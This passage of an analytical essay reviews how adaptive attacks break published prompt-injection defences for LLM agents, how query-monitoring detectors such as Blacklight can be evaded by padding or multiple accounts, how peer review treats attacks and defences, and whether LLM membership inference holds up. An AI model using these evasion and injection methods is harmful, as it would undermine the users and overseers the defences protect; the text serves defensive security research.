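- Three defences work through the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective prompt that its authors found by optimisation. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO.
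- Three defences train the model on examples of attacks. The success rate was 100% against Circuit Breakers and 96% against MetaSecAlign, whose authors had reported 2%. Against StruQ the attack worked in every case the team tried.
- Four defences are filters, separate models that screen what goes in or comes out. The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.
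- Two defences rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. The attack bypassed Data Sentinel in every case. Against MELON it succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

Participants in the human competition collectively solved every challenge eventually, including all 29 scenarios that the search attack also attempted. The search attack succeeded in 69% of those 29. Most individual human attempts failed, however. When MELON protected one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% on the same task without it. But an attacker who can make 800 independent attempts at a 0.4% success rate has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.996^{800}$).

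These per-attempt rates are too noisy to rank the defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that only blocks text is very unlikely to make the model behind it easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who attempted each challenge and how hard they tried.

The paper's results on AgentDojo show why static tests were misleading. In this benchmark, an AI agent handles tasks such as travel bookings and office messages, and some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The benchmark's static attack is a single fixed template. The table gives the paper's results for eight set-ups of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

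| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success | Utility (ordinary tasks completed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
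| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON stopped every static attack here, but the search attack got through 89% of the time. Against GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded even with no defence, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini would therefore have received a perfect score on the standard test. Nasr and colleagues also point out that many defenders train on known attacks, and that public collections of attacks are so small that a model can learn to recognise the examples without learning to resist new ones. Such a model would still be of some use in most areas of machine learning, but in security an attacker can avoid whatever the model has learned to recognise.

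### Re-tests in 2026

Later teams have retested MetaSecAlign, a Llama model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, and their results vary widely. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that static attacks succeed 28.9% of the time and a basic adaptive attack only 5.5% of the time, but an attacker model trained against the defence succeeds 94.0% of the time, compared with 97.9% when there is no defence. So "adaptive" testing is not a single standard, and how badly a defence breaks depends heavily on the attacker.

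The result can also depend on how testers set up the defence. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports a 32.0% attack success rate against the same defence, or 20.4% if the hostile text goes into the separate input role that Meta AI intended. The paper treats the higher figure as the realistic one because a deployed system can't identify hostile text in advance. A defender could fairly reply that a system can usually distinguish text from its user from text from a web page.

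JBShield, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak, had a reported attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) designed an attack specifically for it that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. They then built their own defence. The best attack they could devise against it, with full knowledge of how it works, succeeded 7% of the time and required 13 times as much computation. Given the record of earlier defences, that 7% also deserves some doubt until other people have tried to break the defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study that bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences it evaluated.

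Some defenders now make narrower claims. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, limits its claims to static attacks. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but in most set-ups it made no progress because the attacker never received a signal to learn from. A few years earlier, they might well have reported this as proof of robustness. Instead, they write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leave the runs out of their results.

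### How the defences were chosen

A list of broken defences can mislead if researchers include only weak ones. Tramèr and colleagues say they reported on all thirteen defences they initially selected, whatever the results. But they picked defences to illustrate ideas, and if they expected two to fail in the same way they included only one, so the thirteen aren't a random sample of published work. Even a random sample of that size could miss sound defences. If one defence in five were sound, thirteen random picks would all be flawed about 5% of the time ($0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$), and if one in ten were sound, about a quarter of the time.

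Sabre was plainly not a random pick. Carlini calls it an "n equals 1 anecdote" in his talk, and he raises the objection himself that a critic can always find papers that are easy to attack. His total of 30 or more published defences has a related problem: without knowing how many he attacked and failed to break, nobody can turn it into a rate. (Researchers have little reason to publish a failed attack.)

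The selection of defences in the 2025 study favoured the attackers, as Nasr and colleagues openly state. They left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL, in which the system decides what to do before it reads any untrusted material. Planted instructions then can't change the plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the scenarios. They omitted these defences because they suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. The "twelve out of twelve" result therefore excludes the defences most likely to survive. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether CaMeL and similar systems would withstand a strong attack designed for them.

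AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers can run on image classifiers without adjustment, provides a broader and less selective test. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the public leaderboard of the same name, reports that a large-scale study using AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publications had claimed in almost every case. Overstated claims were therefore common well beyond the papers that critics had singled out.

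Defences can still be useful even when their results are overstated. In late 2020 the RobustBench leaderboard listed 45 defended models for CIFAR-10, and 34 of them still classified at least 40% of the photographs correctly under attack. An ordinary model scored 0%, and only four of the defended models scored below 2%. The leaderboard is also selective, because it accepts only models that meet certain restrictions, which make its automatic test more reliable. A reader who saw only this list would find defences disappointing, but not as hopeless as they seem from the break studies alone.

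The record is a good reason to discount a low attack success rate that comes from the defenders' own static tests. It is much weaker evidence about whether the idea behind a defence is good, and Tramèr and colleagues explicitly decline to say that the techniques they broke have no merit. The record also does not show that attack papers in general are reliable. These attacks were credible because the attackers released code, obtained the defenders' agreement or, as Nasr and colleagues did, checked by hand that each success was real.

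### What a break leaves standing

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, rather than how much effort it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no security in the cryptographers' sense. A defence that takes attackers a day to break might still be useful to a company that asks, as Gaynor would, whether attacking its email assistant is worthwhile for anyone.

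This objection doesn't help many of the twelve defences much, because the search attack needed few queries. It was allowed up to 800 per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 13 queries with no defence and 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, so both were broken with almost no extra queries. PIGuard did better, raising the median to 46 queries and stopping 29% of the attacks, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues concede that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

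Stronger models have since made the attacker's budget matter more. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resists 87% of attacks when the attacker may query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget. Whether it counts as broken depends on which attacker the defender faces. A one-third success rate would be intolerable for an agent that can move money, but an attacker who risks exposure with each attempt may not be able to make even 150 queries.

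Some protections outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tests nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker, in more than 20,000 attacks that try to make a model reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checks each reply before the user sees it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This test favours a filter because the defender knows exactly which secrets to look for. Dangerous advice would be harder for a similar check to recognise.

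### Adversarial training and the plateau

Adversarial training is the main defence for image classifiers that has survived later attacks. It minimises the network's average worst-case loss, the standard measure of vulnerability. At each training step, an attack searches for an altered image that the current network gets wrong, and training then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce that error. The examples therefore improve along with the network. A defence trained on a fixed set of old attacks lacks these improving examples, which is why Nasr and colleagues expect such defences to fail against new attacks.

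Progress is easiest to follow on CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. The adversarially trained model from the ICLR 2018 paper *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* classified 44.04% of the images correctly under AutoAttack. By October 2020 the best model had reached 65.87%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reported 75.28% for the best of the 98 models then on the leaderboard. These figures are upper limits, since an attack better than AutoAttack could lower them.

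Carlini told his audience in 2024 that the field had produced over 9,000 papers in ten years and then reached a plateau. In 2020 he had been fairly optimistic, because the trend at the time pointed to a best score of something like 90% by 2024. The actual figure was 75%, which supports his disappointment, but "plateau" is a little too strong because progress slowed sharply without stopping. The best score rose by about 22 points between the 2018 paper and late 2020, and by another 9 or so afterwards. Carlini also allows that the problem may have been too hard as posed, since the attacker has complete access to the model and can change every pixel.

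No model in Bunzel's 2026 list is newer than 2024. This may reflect the upkeep of the RobustBench leaderboard as much as the pace of research. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, showed no updates to RobustBench's code since the end of March that year, so newer results could exist without appearing on the leaderboard.

Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on this benchmark. He complains that defence papers almost never report this comparison, so readers who see a defence's gain in robustness can't tell how much accuracy was lost.

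Researchers are now applying the same idea to prompt injection. *SecPO* (2026) combines adversarial training with a new training objective and reports that adaptive attacks succeed about a tenth as often as they do against MetaSecAlign's method. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters averaged 89.1% on six tests of ordinary ability with the defence and 88.9% without it. *SecOPD* uses a different training method and reports that an attacker trained specifically against it succeeds 9.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the same kind of attacker against MetaSecAlign. Both papers used much stronger attacks than the static tests behind most of the twelve defences of 2025, but the team that proposed each defence also ran the tests.

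## The case that attacks are judged too leniently and defences too strictly

Most of the tests that broke those defences gave the attacker a model to work on and let the attack run for as long as it made progress. Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research and Stony Brook University argued in October 2024 that these rules are a large part of why so few defences survive, though they accept that many proposed defences were bad.

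In their account, the broken defences made reviewers suspicious, and reviewers came to demand that a new defence be nearly perfect. It has to withstand both existing attacks, often under an unrealistic threat model, and future ones. A reviewer who suspects that the tests were too weak can ask for more, but researchers rarely have time to run them during the short review period, so reviewers often reject the paper on suspicion alone. Researchers then have little reason to keep improving defences. Attack papers, meanwhile, can be accepted with only a vague description of how somebody would carry out the attack on a real system.

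Eykholt and colleagues also mention that a defence can get through review by being too complicated for a reviewer to find the flaw in time. If that is right, reviewers are selecting for complexity, which is a bad property in a defence. One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke combined three networks, four scoring terms, a lot of randomness and a separate detector, and standard attacks failed against it. Only one of the four terms mattered much. An attack on the image features that the classifier relied on then succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, an attacker could submit the same unaltered digit until the model misread it, which happened by chance 5% to 10% of the time.

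### What the attacker may do and the defender may not

The usual rules go back to the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who wrote that it is "not meaningful" to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, for instance to fewer than several thousand iterations. That was sensible advice for finding out whether a defence merely hides a model's gradients, but Eykholt and colleagues object that it has become the general standard for a reasonable threat. This standard considers the model in isolation from the system around it. The attacker can probe the model indefinitely without being noticed, while the defender can act only once, before the attack starts, and only within the model.

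A company that runs a model as a service has other options. It can log queries, limit how many each customer sends, suspend an account or ask a person to investigate. Under the usual rules, none of this counts, on the grounds that a knowledgeable attacker could get around it. Eykholt and colleagues looked at the 31 defences against altered inputs in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library for testing models, and all 31 either filter inputs or try to make the model better at handling them. (A library for testing models will naturally list defences that sit in models, so this is fairly weak evidence about the whole field.)

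In ordinary computer security, an attack has several stages, and defenders try to interfere at every one. An early stage is reconnaissance, in which the attacker gathers information about the target. Attack papers in machine learning tend to assume that this stage is over and the attacker already has the model, or unlimited use of it.

### The hospital records

The main example is an attack described in *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), which was presented at USENIX Security, a leading conference. Some hospitals let staff open records freely, because they may need them in an emergency, and look for improper access afterwards. The detection software treats the access log as a graph in which each line connects an employee to a patient's record, and it flags unusual lines for review. In the attack, a doctor or nurse who wants to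 read a forbidden record also opens other records, chosen to make the forbidden one look ordinary. These "covering accesses" must not look suspicious either. The researchers tried this on a year of logs from a major hospital and fooled the detectors.

Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would carry out the attack, which assumes white-box access to the detector. Xu's team justified that assumption by pointing out that attackers can infer a model's internals from its answers. But the hospital's IT staff presumably run the detector, and a nurse never sees its answers. It would be odd for a nurse to ask for access or to send the detector many strange queries.

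The attacker also needs to know what everyone else has been looking at. When the attacker knew the whole graph, the attack hid the target access 77% of the time and the covering accesses 100% of the time. With partial knowledge these rates fell to 70% and 25%, so the covering accesses would usually give the attacker away. Even partial knowledge would be hard to get. A week of logs contains 82,498 accesses on average, so knowing 30% of them means knowing about 24,700. Eykholt's team estimated that a doctor working all seven days would observe 140, based on a survey figure of 20 patients a day for American physicians. The doctor would have to infer the other 24,600 correctly, because the experiments did not test an attacker with wrong information about the graph. Someone in the IT department might have all this information, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

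The estimate of 140 is probably too low. It counts one access per patient, although a single visit may leave several entries in the log, and the attack's threat model also lets the attacker watch colleagues. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the doctor would still know less than 6% of what the attack requires.

The objection to white-box access is less decisive, because Xu and colleagues found that their attack carries over from one detection algorithm to another. An attacker could therefore prepare it on a home-made detector, though building one requires log data, which is again hard to get. Xu's team did consider what was realistic in at least one case, a poisoning attack in which the covering accesses enter the data that the detector learns from. They reported that this attack fails unless the attacker has "unrealistic capabilities" such as injecting over 10,000 accesses.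 Yet knowing 24,700 accesses seems no more realistic for a nurse than making 10,000.

So the criticism of this attack is mostly right, though the attack may not be typical. Eykholt's team call it representative of the state of the art, but they picked it themselves and did not grade a sample of attack papers in the same way.

### Kerckhoffs' principle and the worst case

Supporters of the usual rules would reply that a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, because designs leak, employees change jobs, and an attacker may know someone who works on the system. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, made a similar argument in 1883 when he wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands.

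Kerckhoffs' principle is a good reason to assume that attackers know which defence they face, but a weaker reason to assume that they have the model's weights. The principle allows a key to stay secret because it can be replaced. Weights don't quite fit that exception, because replacing them means training again, so a careful defender of a valuable model should plan for their theft. That is a judgement about theft, and it will differ between a hospital's log detector and a model that anyone can download.

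Monitoring and rate limits are consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as they still work when the attacker knows how they operate. The principle assumes that the attacker knows the system, not that he can make unlimited attempts without consequences. Banks, for example, lock an account after a few wrong passwords, and a thief who knows this gets no extra guesses.

Another argument for the usual rules is that the worst case is a safe upper bound, as long as the laboratory allows everything that real attackers can do. If the best laboratory attack succeeds 2% of the time, no real attacker will do better, which is an excellent reason to trust the defence. But if the best laboratory attack succeeds 98% of the time, the best real one could succeed anywhere from 0% to 98%, so the test can't show that a defence is useless in practice. And when almost every defence fails the test, it no longer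 helps anyone choose between them.

The people who break defences have a fair answer to the charge that their rules are unrealistic. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each of the thirteen defences they studied under the threat model that its own authors had claimed, including white-box access. But reviewers may have pushed those authors to claim so much. Eykholt says the papers wouldn't have been published if they had claimed less, and Carlini himself has remarked that defences with a narrow scope tend to get rejected.

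### Catching attackers while they probe

Eykholt and colleagues tested a simple form of monitoring to show what defenders lose under the usual rules. They trained two versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with adversarial training, and attacked each with two methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack that takes many smaller versions of the step used to alter the panda. Square Attack is a black-box method that changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack. Without monitoring, both attacks eventually succeeded in all 100 trials against both models.

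Both methods submit a long series of nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. Blacklight, an existing detector, exploits this by reducing each query to a fingerprint that similar images tend to share and raising an alarm if the fingerprint matches one from the last 50 queries. It does this without having to determine whether an image is adversarial. When Blacklight is in use, an attacker has to fool the classifier before the alarm goes off.

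| Model | Attack | Average queries to succeed without a detector | Attacks caught by Blacklight, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PGD (white-box) | 7 | 59 |
| Adversarially trained | PGD (white-box) | 21 | 93 |
| Ordinary | Square Attack (black-box) | 63 | 76 |
| Adversarially trained | Square Attack (black-box) | 72 | 87 |

Adversarial training and monitoring work much better together than apart. Against the ordinary model, PGD often succeeds in its first round, when the detector has nothing to compare. Adversarial training seldom stops the attack for good, but it usually forces a second round, which triggers the detector. Testing each protection separately, as the usual rules require, would have shown that adversarial training stopped none of the 100 attacks and that monitoring missed 41. A cruder detector, which only measures how much the pixels differ between queries, caught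 94 of the 100 PGD attacks on the adversarially trained model, so the result does not depend on Blacklight's more sophisticated method.

The 93 comes from a strange test, because an attacker with white-box access has a copy of the model and can do all the probing privately, then submit one finished image. Blacklight would have nothing to match it with. Eykholt and colleagues concede that a robust model is necessary against an attacker who arrives with the image ready, and that a public interface is highly unlikely to reveal white-box information. The 87 for Square Attack is more useful, since a black-box attacker has to query the model. Even that attacker can get round Blacklight by sending varied, innocent-looking queries, training a substitute model on the answers and preparing the attack on the substitute. Eykholt's team mention this possibility but don't solve it.

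The simulation's result is also hard to reconcile with a separate test that used the same limit on pixel changes. In that test, the adversarially trained model classified 81.32% of images correctly under Square Attack, only slightly fewer than the 82.60% it classified correctly without any attack. In the simulation, Square Attack beat the same model in all 100 trials, after an average of 72 queries. This may be because each round of the simulation starts from the last altered image and applies the limit afresh, so that the changes add up to more than the limit. If so, the simulation made the attack too easy, and an attacker who kept to the limit would probably need more rounds and get caught more often.

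### The patient attacker

An attacker who knows about Blacklight can hide the suspicious queries among harmless ones. Eykholt and colleagues tried this against the adversarially trained model by inserting random CIFAR-10 photographs between rounds of the attack.

| Harmless queries between attack rounds | PGD wins, out of 100 | Square Attack wins, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 13 |
| 7 | 14 | 16 |
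| 15 | 20 | 19 |
| 35 | 25 | 23 |

(In the last row for Square Attack, the wins for the two sides add up to only 90, so something is missing there.)

Judging by these figures, monitoring works well and still catches three quarters of the PGD attacks in the last row. But the text beside the table says that an attacker who uses a gap "larger than 35" succeeds almost 100% of the time. The table has no row above 35, so it neither contradicts nor supports this claim, but a jump from 25% to almost 100% just past 35 would be hard to explain. Blacklight keeps the last 50 queries in memory, so after 36 harmless photographs the last suspicious one is still there. The jump should come at about 50, when the harmless queries have pushed the suspicious one out, and the same passage also gives 50 as the point up to which the detector works. Beyond that point the attacker should do about as well as with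 no detector, and in this experiment attacks without a detector always succeed. The success rate of almost 100% is therefore believable, but the figure of 35 is probably a mistake.

The value of monitoring depends more on how many extra queries the trick takes than on the slip. PGD needed about 7 rounds and Square Attack about 15, so filling each gap between rounds with 50 photographs takes roughly 300 harmless queries for PGD and 700 for Square Attack, which isn't much of an obstacle. But the attacker has to guess how many queries the defender remembers, and a guess that is too low sets off the alarm. Remembering 50,000 queries instead of 50 would also multiply the number of harmless queries needed by a thousand. In Kerckhoffs' terms, the length of the memory could serve as a key if the defender picks it at random and changes it now and then.

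Attackers can respond by opening many accounts and sending one suspicious query from each, so the detector has to compare every user's queries with everyone else's. That could cause false alarms, so Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and found no false matches. These results are encouraging, but they come from standard test collections, and real customers upload the same holiday picture twice or send five photos taken a second apart. A memory shared by all users also fills up with other people's queries. If its size is fixed, an attacker can wait until those queries have replaced their own.

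Eykholt's team also cite work on stealthier attacks. Ryan Feng and colleagues have designed an attack against detectors of this type, and Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues have reduced the number of "bad" queries, the ones a security system would flag, to a few hundred per attack. Eykholt's team reply that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. That is true when each query is an attempt to upload malware, but less obviously true when it is a slightly odd photograph. They claim more cautiously that monitoring slows attackers down and gives the system time to respond, and the experiment supports this.

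### Rejecting sound defences and accepting broken ones

The evidence for excessive suspicion of defences comes from two papers that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer of the first called its defence "merely a clever version of gradient masking" whose discrete operations only made attacks harder to design. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the reviewers had no clear attack in mind. A reviewer of the second told its authors to follow community guidelines and test against adaptive attacks, which they had already done. They asked how to design a more effective one, and nobody answered. Eykholt and colleagues do not claim that either defence works.

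The first defence's history makes it a less simple example of injustice. It extends the method of *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (2018), which was designed for attackers who can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. Most photographs consist largely of a few strong frequencies, so the method estimates these from the altered picture, rebuilds the picture from them and gives the result to the classifier. The method came with a proof of recovery against "worst-case adversaries" who stay within the pixel limit.

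NIPS (2018), the conference now called NeurIPS, accepted that earlier paper and published the reviews. One reviewer found the experiments compelling and spent most of the report on typos. Another noticed that the proof shows only that the rebuilt picture is close to the original, which doesn't guarantee the right label, because the altered panda is also close to the original. This reviewer "would not be surprised" if somebody bypassed the defence, but still called the paper a good contribution.

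Tramèr and colleagues bypassed the defence in 2020. The original tests had created attack images using an undefended network and then checked whether the defence could repair them. Tramèr's team treated the repair step and the classifier as one system and ran an existing attack on both. They had to change a median of 14.8 pixels to fool the combined system, about the same as the 15 for a network with no defence. The original paper had claimed over 75% accuracy on digits with 55 pixels changed, although 25 changes are enough to make a person read a different digit.

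Both sets of reviewers suspected a flaw, but the first set accepted the paper and the second rejected its successor. The first suspicion was correct, but nobody has shown that the second was. The successor uses different recovery algorithms, and Tramèr's team didn't test it. The earlier method's failure also doesn't support the ICLR reviewer's particular reason, because that method had no discrete operations that hid its gradients. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2020) still published the successor at another conference that July, in *Compressive Recovery Defense*, claiming that it is effective against state-of-the-art attacks.

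Critics say reviewers reject good defences, as Eykholt's team suspect, and accept broken ones, as Carlini showed with Sabre. Both can be true if reviewers can't tell good defences from broken ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conference receives 100 defence papers and 20 of the defences are sound.

| Reviewers | Sound defences accepted | Flawed defences accepted | Flawed share of accepted papers |
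|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell them apart, accept 25% | 5 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 80% |
| Cannot tell them apart, accept 10% | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% |
| Accept 60% of sound and 10% of flawed | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 40% |

Suppose 20 of 100 defence papers are sound, but reviewers can't tell which. If they accept a quarter of the papers, they will on average reject 15 sound defences and accept 20 flawed ones. If they become stricter and accept only a tenth, they will reject 18 sound defences, and the accepted papers will be no more reliable than before. The proportion of sound papers among those accepted will rise only if reviewers get better at telling sound defences from flawed ones.

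Reviewers are probably somewhere between the first row and the last. Eykholt and colleagues point out that reviewers handle an enormous number of submissions and can't rerun the experiments. Some flaws, however, can be spotted just by reading the paper. The paper for another defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half the full range, the same warning sign as in Sabre's figures. The paper presented this result as evidence *against* gradient masking, and it passed peer review.

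This also suggests why attack papers might have an easier time without any bias in their favour. A reviewer can see that the attack worked in the experiment, but few machine-learning reviewers know enough about hospitals to judge whether a nurse could ever know 24,700 accesses. Some attack papers still meet objections. The first NeurIPS reviews of the paper on the thirteen broken defences were mixed, with concerns about how Tramèr and colleagues had chosen the defences and analysed the results. The reviewers were persuaded after several rounds of discussion, and the final recommendation accepts the paper "although being not perfect". NIPS had shown the same tolerance to a defence paper two years earlier. A few cases like these can't establish a double standard, and neither can a count of published attack and defence papers without knowing how many of each the conferences rejected.

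### Defending the model or the whole system

A model is one component of a system, and defenders should protect the whole system. This part of the argument requires no claim about reviewers. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes a similar position. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their own systems, and the paper argues that fooling a model does not always show that an attacker has got into the larger system. It proposes judging an attack by whether it makes the system violate one of its operational objectives. By that measure, making a model mislabel a picture of a panda does not count as a success unless something depends on the label. The hospital attack, if anybody could carry it out, would be a complete success because the software's whole purpose is to catch improper access.

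Protecting the system also includes responding to attacks that succeed. Eykholt and colleagues praise a 2022 method by Shawn Shan and colleagues that uses forensic techniques to help the owner recover from data poisoning, instead of trying to prevent every attack. It would be hard to give such a method any credit under the usual rules, because it is used only after an attack has succeeded.

How much the surrounding system can help depends on where the attacker does the probing. A hospital's detector gives outsiders no answers, so reconnaissance is difficult and monitoring has a good chance of catching it. An email assistant based on a language model is much harder to protect. An attacker who wants to plant instructions in a victim's inbox can often subscribe to the same assistant, test messages on their own mailbox and send the victim only the finished one. The company that runs the assistant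 might notice the testing, but the victim's employer can't. If the model's weights are public, nobody else sees the testing, and the laboratory's assumption of unlimited access is accurate.

Eykholt has also worked on attacks. He designed small stickers that make computer vision systems misread or ignore road signs, according to Stony Brook University's *Kevin Eykholt, PHD*. The 2024 paper cites his own study of them as an example of an attack that assumes extremely privileged access. If an attacker does get that access, for instance from a similar car bought second-hand, the victim's car passes the doctored sign once, at speed, and the attacker has no account that could be suspended. Protection outside the model would have to come from something like a map that records where the stop signs are.

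## Whether published attacks hold up and reach real systems

If reviewers are too lenient with attack papers, the harm depends on how many of those papers are wrong or irrelevant. A paper is wrong if its experiment did not show what the researchers thought it showed. It is irrelevant to defenders if the experiment worked but no real attacker will be in the same position, as with the nurse who would have to know about 24,700 accesses to hospital records.

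### Membership inference without a control group

Anyone can check the attack on the panda image by seeing that the model labels it wrongly. A single correct answer from a membership inference attack is much weaker evidence, because the attack only guesses whether a text was in the training data, and random guessing would be right half the time on a balanced test. The evidence for such an attack is therefore its success rate, which means little until someone works out what rate is achievable without the attack.

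Most of these attacks start from the model's loss on a text, which measures how badly the model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss on a text suggests that it was in the training data. But some texts are easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on them, and the attacks correct for this in different ways. Zlib divides the loss by the text's compressed size, while Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Researchers usually report the *AUC*, the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen member (a text from the training data) a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

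A clean test needs texts set aside at random before training. Most large models have no such texts available, and training a model just for the test is too expensive, so in 2023 researchers began to assemble test sets after a model's release. WikiMIA, a widely used example, treats Wikipedia pages on events from before 2017 as members and pages on events from 2023 onwards as non-members. If a model was trained between those dates, its training data probably included the older pages and could not have included the newer ones. Min-K% scored 0.74 on WikiMIA against a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, and 0.88 on a similar set of book excerpts against GPT-3. At least ten new attacks followed, tested on sets of the same kind.

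Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, were the first to point out that the members in such a set are all older than the non-members, so a method can score well by recognising old text, whether or not the model was trained on it. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, then measured how well a classifier can tell members from non-members by only counting the words in a text, without querying a language model.

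| Test set | AUC of the original attack | AUC of word counting | Some telltale words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 0.74 | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | 0.88 | 0.94 | didn, wasn, upon |
| Project Gutenberg (whole books) | 0.86 | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online |
| Research papers | 0.68 | 0.69 | 2007, 2010 |

In the last two rows, Meeus and others are criticising their own work, because they had built those datasets for an earlier paper. They had matched the books by publication date, between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg, a free online library, had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files over the years. When Meeus and others cut the first and last tenth of every book, word counting still scored 0.89, partly because the more recently released files contained fewer racial slurs.

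Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, reached the same conclusion independently, within the same week. Their blind methods, which ignore the model entirely, beat the best published attack on all eight test sets they examined. On WikiMIA, with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members as members, the best attack identified 43.2% of members. A rule that looks for dates from 2023 or later identified 52.3%, and word counting identified 94.7%.

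Such differences are surprisingly hard to remove afterwards. One set compared research papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a filename from a conference with a March deadline. Another set, of image captions, used captions that a program had translated into English from other languages as non-members, and real members could be identified by certain Russian letters.

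Most of the published successes disappear on a random split. Duan and colleagues ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose developers had set test data aside. No attack scored above 0.6 on any kind of text except code from GitHub. Meeus and colleagues repeated the test with more recent attacks on six kinds of text, and every score fell between 0.47 and 0.54. They also found a likely reason for the GitHub exception. Duan's team had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, and because so much code overlaps, most of what remained was unusual. Counting words scores 0.68 on that set, about the same as the attacks.

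These errors also affect research on defences, because other researchers had used the same test sets to judge whether watermarking protects privacy and whether a method had made a model forget particular texts. If an attack mainly detects dates, its success or failure against a defence shows very little about whether the defence protects privacy or makes the model forget.

### How much models do leak

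Language models do leak membership under some conditions, mainly when training repeats the same text. Developers typically train a large model for about one pass through an enormous collection of text, so most documents appear once in training. Duan and colleagues found that attacks improved steadily as the number of passes increased. In another experiment, researchers planted artificial sequences in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. One attack scored 0.54 on sequences that appeared ten times and 0.70 on those repeated a thousand times.

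Weak attacks only partly explain the low scores. In LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks, the attacker trains many comparison models, some with the record in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) applied LiRA with many comparison models, and the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size in a typical training set-up.

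Even an accurate attack can be unreliable if members are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of members among the records that the attacker asks about, TPR the share of members that the attack catches, and FPR the share of non-members that it wrongly accuses. The proportion of its accusations that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

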